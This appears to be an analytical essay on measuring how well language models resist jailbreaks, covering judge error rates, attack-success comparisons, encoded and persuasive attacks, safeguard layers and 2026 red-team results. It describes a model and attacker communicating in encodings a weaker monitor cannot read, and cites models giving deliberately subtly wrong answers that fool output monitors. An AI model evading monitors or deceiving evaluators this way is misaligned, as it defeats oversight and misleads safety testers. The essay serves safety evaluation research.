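Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. MLCommons suggests that the models may have failed to decode the attacks, been robust to them, or recognised the jailbreak and refused because of its form rather than its content. The judge may also have failed to understand obfuscated answers. MLCommons says that its results can't distinguish among these explanations.

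The way the judge works could also make the gap negative, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge first checks for a refusal and counts a clear one as safe. If a model gives careful but lengthy answers to plain requests and flatly refuses attacked ones, the judge has more chances to mistake a safe answer to a plain request for a harmful one.

Sending harmless requests through the same jailbreaks, as Handa and colleagues did with GPT-5, would help distinguish a robust model from one that rejects the attack's format or can't read it.

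### Why the published error rates can't correct the scores

The researchers measured the judge's errors on 859 responses that people had labelled. The judge missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It would be natural to use these figures to correct the results of the full test. If *t* is the true share of harmful responses, the share that the judge flags should be

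0.836 × *t* + 0.379 × (1 − *t*) = 0.379 + 0.457*t*

At the error rates measured on the labelled sample, the judge would flag 37.9% of responses even if none were harmful. It flagged only 18.65% of the responses to attacked requests. Solving for *t*, the true share of harmful responses, gives −42%, which is impossible, so those error rates can't apply to the full test.

The judge's false-alarm rate, at least, which is the share of safe responses it flags, must have been much lower there. The overall flagged share is a weighted average of that rate and the share of harmful responses it flags. If the judge flags harmful responses more often than safe ones, its false-alarm rate can't have been above the overall flagged share, which was 18.65% for attacked requests and 11.08% for plain ones.

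The most likely reason is that the labelled sample and the full test contain different mixes of responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of clear refusals and 50% of safe responses that look borderline. If borderline responses make up three quarters of the safe responses in the labelled sample, the judge wrongly flags 38% of those safe responses. If they make up one fifth in the full test, the rate falls to about 12%, even though the judge treats each kind of response the same way. MLCommons didn't publish the mix, so this explanation is a guess. The labelled sample was also narrow, with 15 requests and ten attacks, though it covered 12 models.

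The labels may contain errors too. Nine people independently labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe (0.88), but less well on legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). After that, one person labelled each response.

Without the judge's error rates on the full test, the true share of harmful responses under attack is quite uncertain. The judge flagged 18.65% of responses. If it still caught 83.6% of the harmful ones, the true share could be about 22% if it flagged no harmless responses, or about 12% if it wrongly flagged 10% of them.

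The Resilience Gap is less sensitive to errors that are the same for plain and attacked requests, but the researchers found that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge. In the worst case, judging errors could produce the entire 7.57-point gap. This would happen if the true rate were 5% in both conditions and the false-alarm rate rose from about 7% on plain requests to 15% on attacked ones. Nothing suggests that the whole gap arose this way, but nobody has published separate error rates for the two conditions.

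MLCommons also grades each model relative to a reference model. This is meant to offset errors that affect all models alike, but MLCommons acknowledges that it doesn't remove errors that vary from one model to another.

### When the judge errs more on one model

Errors that vary between models can create a trend from nothing. Take two invented models that both give harmful responses to 20% of attacks, and a judge that catches 85% of harmful responses from either. It wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses from model A and 15% of those from model B. The measured rates are then

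A: 0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 5% = 21%

B: 0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 15% = 29%

If B is the better reasoner, it will look as though reasoning made it more vulnerable.

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still create a false difference between them, so checking for equal accuracy isn't enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge is more lenient on the first system, where it flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of safe ones, than on the second, where it flags 90% and 30%.

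When researchers know both error rates for a model, they can correct its score:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives 20% for both A and B. But the error rates have to come from a representative sample of each model's own responses to the same kind of attack, and most studies don't have such a sample.

False alarms may be more common on strong models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are deliberately and subtly wrong. More capable models did this better, and their answers fooled every output-only monitor tested. A judge that can't spot the errors will count these answers as successful attacks. Reasoning models can also set off false alarms by discussing a harmful request before they refuse it, as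 Handa and colleagues found with gpt-oss-20b.

On the other hand, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges had slightly more trouble with responses from smaller models. It compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. They were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so taking a vote among judges does not reliably fix this.

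Those results come from an unusually hard sample. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and they considered 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. This left out the ordinary refusals that judges recognise easily, so the judges would appear much more accurate if tested on everything the models wrote. Judges may well err in different directions for different sets of models, which is a reason to measure the direction each time rather than assume it.

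### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. One is "conceptual coherence", which means that both rates rest on comparable definitions of success, harmful goals and limits on the attacker. The other is "measurement validity", which means that both rates are measured accurately. Using the same judge and the same prompts for every model does not guarantee either condition.

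Comparing success rates can be misleading when attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival. The new attack generated 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. With 392 independent attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

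They then sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In an earlier study using the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that repetition can account for much of the success credited to a clever attack.

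Repeated attempts also produce more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 safe responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this kind of problem with an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. Among the attacks tested on one small model, this one had the highest success rate before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

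Requiring several harmful verdicts instead of one lowers the measured success rate. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when a judge had to give the same harmful verdict ten times in a row. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, which made its verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. With one judge, there was an extra drop that grew with the size of the target model and reached 20 points at 70 billion parameters. The number of verdicts required could therefore change an apparent trend with model size, although the test set had only ten prompts.

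A coded attack can also have dozens of settings, and the choice of settings can matter more than the choice of model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 versions of a coded attack on 100 requests.

| Model | Best setting | Average of all settings | At least one setting worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
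| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

All three columns are legitimate success rates, but they measure different things, so comparing one model's best setting with another's average would be meaningless. Even a comparison of best settings can mislead. Mistral's best setting, at 81%, left all 26 letters unchanged, so the model had nothing to decode. That rate shows how often Mistral answered unencoded requests and isn't evidence that it was vulnerable to codes. Among the settings that did change letters, its highest rate was 28%.

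The requests also have to be harmful. The 160 requests in the Llama 2 7B experiment came from a set that included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the relevant company policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Rates for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because one category may contain much milder requests than another.

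A flawed set of test requests can distort comparisons even when every model gets the same set. If 30 of 100 supposedly harmful requests are in fact harmless, a model that answers only those 30 could have a measured attack success rate of 30%. A model that refuses all 100 would score zero and look safer, though it differs only in refusing the 30 harmless requests.

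## Deployed frontier systems: capability, safeguards and outside monitors

The language model is only one part of a commercial chatbot. Besides giving the model safety training, the developer may run separate models that monitor requests and replies, and may restrict or ban suspicious accounts. An attack can fail at any of these layers, so a low success rate doesn't show that the model itself refused.

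Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If the same attacks succeeded more often on Mythos, the difference would come from the safeguards, since both forms reason equally well.

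Safeguards can change which model answers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the previous version, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on a fallback model that the safeguards had switched to. Counting those as attacks on Fable 5.1 would measure the fallback model's weakness instead.

Capability scores depend on safeguards too. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to security. A strict filter can therefore make the same model look less capable and more robust.

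The same prompt can also get different answers depending on the user's account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A researcher who sends thousands of harmful requests might be flagged, which would make the system look more robust than it is for a new user.

### What an R² of 0.097 means

In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with how well they resisted attacks. It found an R² of 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores statistically accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in predicting its robustness by only about 5%, since √(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.95.

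The R² of 0.097 doesn't show whether more capable models were more or less robust, but Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, that they tended to be slightly more robust. The correlation between capability and robustness was therefore about +0.31, the square root of 0.097. If capability made models more vulnerable, this correlation would be negative. The relationship in the 2026 competition was about as strong and also slightly favoured capable models.

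The Institute's data came from an earlier competition, which it ran with the company Gray Swan AI in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the organisers selected 4,700 of these to try on 19 models. If the Institute's figure covers those 19, the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.17 to 0.67, so the true relationship could be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strongly positive.

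The competition is also a poor test of structured attacks. Its most common strategies required no decoding, since they were plain-text deceptions about who was giving the instructions or what the model had already decided. The overall success rate also combined very different attacks. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat.

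The organisers also examined capability and reached much the same conclusion as the Institute. They noted that o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed greatly in robustness, while GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o without being correspondingly more robust. The first comparison is weaker than it looks because o4-mini wasn't in the competition and none of the attacks were designed to beat it. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and this could explain some of the slight advantage of capable models.

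The organisers' results on reasoning were inconclusive. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering but was not correspondingly more robust than Gemini models that didn't. They concluded that extra computation helps only if the model uses it to deal with the attack. This conclusion fits the mixed results of later experiments on reasoning effort.

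Capability is only weakly related to robustness even when nobody is attacking. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) tested ten models on tasks in which some information was missing, irrelevant or wrong. More capable models tended to lose less of their performance, but the trend was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed by one point on a capability index, yet on one benchmark Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%.

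A weak correlation doesn't show that capability has a weak effect, because two strong effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose that each step up in capability raises attack success by 5 percentage points, and each unit of investment in safeguards lowers it by 10. If companies invest 0.7 units more for each step in capability, attack success will change by

5 − (0.7 × 10) = −2 points per step

A chart of these invented models would show the more capable ones as slightly safer, even though capability itself made them easier to attack. The opposite could also happen if developers of less capable models put more effort into safety.

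### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it has tested. But some systems now take much more effort to break. Using an attack that was already public, an expert needed ten minutes to get one system to answer requests about biological misuse. Doing the same with another system, released six months later, took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

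Two unnamed systems can't establish a trend, and time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. The first system might have taken much longer to break if nobody had published a suitable attack. But Davies says his team has become better at attacking over its two years of work, so the difficulty may have increased more than the times suggest.

The Institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into their defences. The best evidence comes from comparing different requests to the same model. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general reasoning ability was the same in both cases, so it can't easily explain a thirtyfold difference. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in defences for particular topics.

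However, some topics are easier to defend than others. The Institute points out that developers can block requests more freely when those requests have few legitimate uses. The thirtyfold difference may therefore be partly due to the topics, and equal effort on every topic might not make the safeguards equally hard to break.

### When the model can read what its monitor can't

The Institute also describes how a more capable model could be easier to attack. Developers often use a weaker model as a monitor, partly because it is cheaper to run. If an attacker and the main model communicate in an encoding that the monitor can't decode, the monitor won't detect that the conversation is harmful. The Institute presents this as a possibility rather than a measured effect.

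As before, *d* is the model's decoding rate and *c* its compliance once decoded. Let *m* be the share of coded requests that the monitor can read, and *k* the share of harmful exchanges it blocks when it can read them. Suppose the model can decode everything the monitor can, and gives no harmful answers to requests it can't decode. The share of requests that get a harmful response past the monitor is then

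*c* × (*d* − *k* × *m*)

If the monitor blocks every harmful exchange it can read, *k* is 1 and the risk becomes *c* × (*d* − *m*). It then depends on how often the model complies and on the gap between what the model can read and what the monitor can read. In the table's invented example, the model complies with 20% of the requests it decodes, and the monitor blocks 90% of the harmful exchanges it can read.

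| System | Model can decode | Monitor can read | Harmful responses that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old monitor | 30% | 27% | 1.1% |
| New model, old monitor | 90% | 27% | 13.1% |
| New model, new monitor | 90% | 81% | 3.4% |

Replacing only the model triples the share of requests it can decode, but the share of requests that get through rises more than elevenfold. The system becomes less safe because the monitor now misses most of the requests the model can decode. The new model is no more likely than the old one to comply with a request it has decoded.

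A monitor less capable than the model can narrow the gap by using decoding that the model has already done. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring the model's written reasoning, which may reveal a harmful answer even if the final reply is encoded. It also recommends classifiers that read the model's internal activity. OpenAI added such classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect misuse in cybersecurity.

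Timm and colleagues also advise developers to build filters that understand common encodings, structured data and text in images. Such filters help with known formats, but attackers can invent new ones, a point Handa and colleagues made about safety training. A filter could instead block everything it can't read, but it would also block harmless uses of unfamiliar languages and formats.

### Tests of the systems of 2026

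Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested leading commercial systems in June and July 2026. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks, of which 1,000 were random combinations and 500 were designed by an experienced attacker. The harmful requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five subject areas.

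| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. All of these were leading models from their companies, so the large differences between them are hard to explain by capability alone. Judging errors are also an unlikely explanation. The automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful attacks in a human-labelled sample, which could lower the counts somewhat but could hardly reduce hundreds of jailbreaks to zero.

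But a system that scores zero may still be breakable. If no attack works in a random sample of 1,000, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. There were more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 might work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust systems.

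Seventeen of the 67 attack techniques were structured, meaning they changed the form of the request, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image. Each attack used at most one of these, because combining several tended to produce prompts that the models couldn't read. The test therefore left out layered codes like those that worked best on GPT-4o in one of Handa and colleagues' experiments. The totals also combine structured and unstructured attacks, so they don't measure how well the systems resisted encoded requests.

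Differences in reasoning settings probably don't explain the ranking. Timm and colleagues ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, but first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level. They believe more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak. If they are right, Grok and Gemini did worst even though the settings gave them an advantage.

Nicola Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested encodings more directly in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026), which he later extended to a third Claude model. The study used 7,826 harmful requests. The later version counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the response harmful.

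| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, including encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated search using the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row gives the success rate per attempt. Each of the six disguises tried on a request counts as one attempt, whereas the search could try many prompts in a single attempt. The disguises still do badly if we count by request. They succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so they worked on at most about 1% of the requests.

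Franco concludes that safety training has largely closed these well-known gaps. That fits Handa and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 could decode most of their coded requests but rarely complied. However, Franco doesn't report sending harmless requests in the same codes, so his results don't show how many of the harmful ones the Claude models could read. Some of the disguises, such as role-play, required no decoding. The encodings were common, so the result may not apply to newly invented codes.

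The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust in the two tests that all three models took. The results are hard to compare because Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may have been better at finding weaknesses, and because the models replied at different rates. In those two tests, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%.

Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded at similar rates of 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 therefore did better than Opus 4.8 in that test almost entirely because it failed to reply more often. Franco interprets an empty reply as the model declining to engage, but a filter outside the model could also produce one. For persuasive rewordings, the rates still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. These attacks were in ordinary language, so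 better decoding can't explain why Fable 5.1 did so much worse than Fable 5.

### Does investment explain robustness?

Timm and colleagues credit the most robust systems to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Their comparison of two Grok models also suggests that targeted work improves robustness. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had about as many or more in every other subject area. Because only biology improved, better general reasoning is an unlikely explanation.

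A developer can also improve a system's robustness without changing the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. paddo reports that the model's parameters stayed the same, so the improvement can't have come from better reasoning. The 99% figure covers only this one technique.

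It is harder to show that investment explains the differences *between* models, because the most capable ones may also receive the most protection. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's classifiers because the model had become better at cybersecurity. If other companies do the same, a comparison of their models will mix the effect of capability with that of the extra safeguards, and capable models might look safe only because developers have worked harder to protect them.

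OpenAI's figures have the same problem. In its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, which is plausible, but Astra is also a newer and more capable model. The FAR.AI researchers found no universal jailbreak for Sol, despite its lower refusal rate in OpenAI's tests. Safeguards outside the model may have stopped many attacks that Sol would not have refused. This is only a possible explanation, because the two tests used different attacks and standards of success.

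Investment is also hard to measure. If the main evidence that a company invested heavily is that its system is hard to break, explaining the system's robustness by that investment is circular. Deployment dates and the number of safeguards are better evidence, but they don't show how much work went into each safeguard. Capability and investment may also reinforce each other, because a stronger model may learn more from the same safety training.

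There is therefore much stronger evidence that safeguards can greatly improve robustness than that capability alone has little effect. A direct test would run the same plain and coded attacks on an older and a newer model, with the monitors on and off. Researchers could then see whether the newer model complied more often or the monitor caught fewer of the attacks on it. Such tests are practical, since OpenAI has already let the UK AI Security Institute switch off selected safeguards to examine the others.
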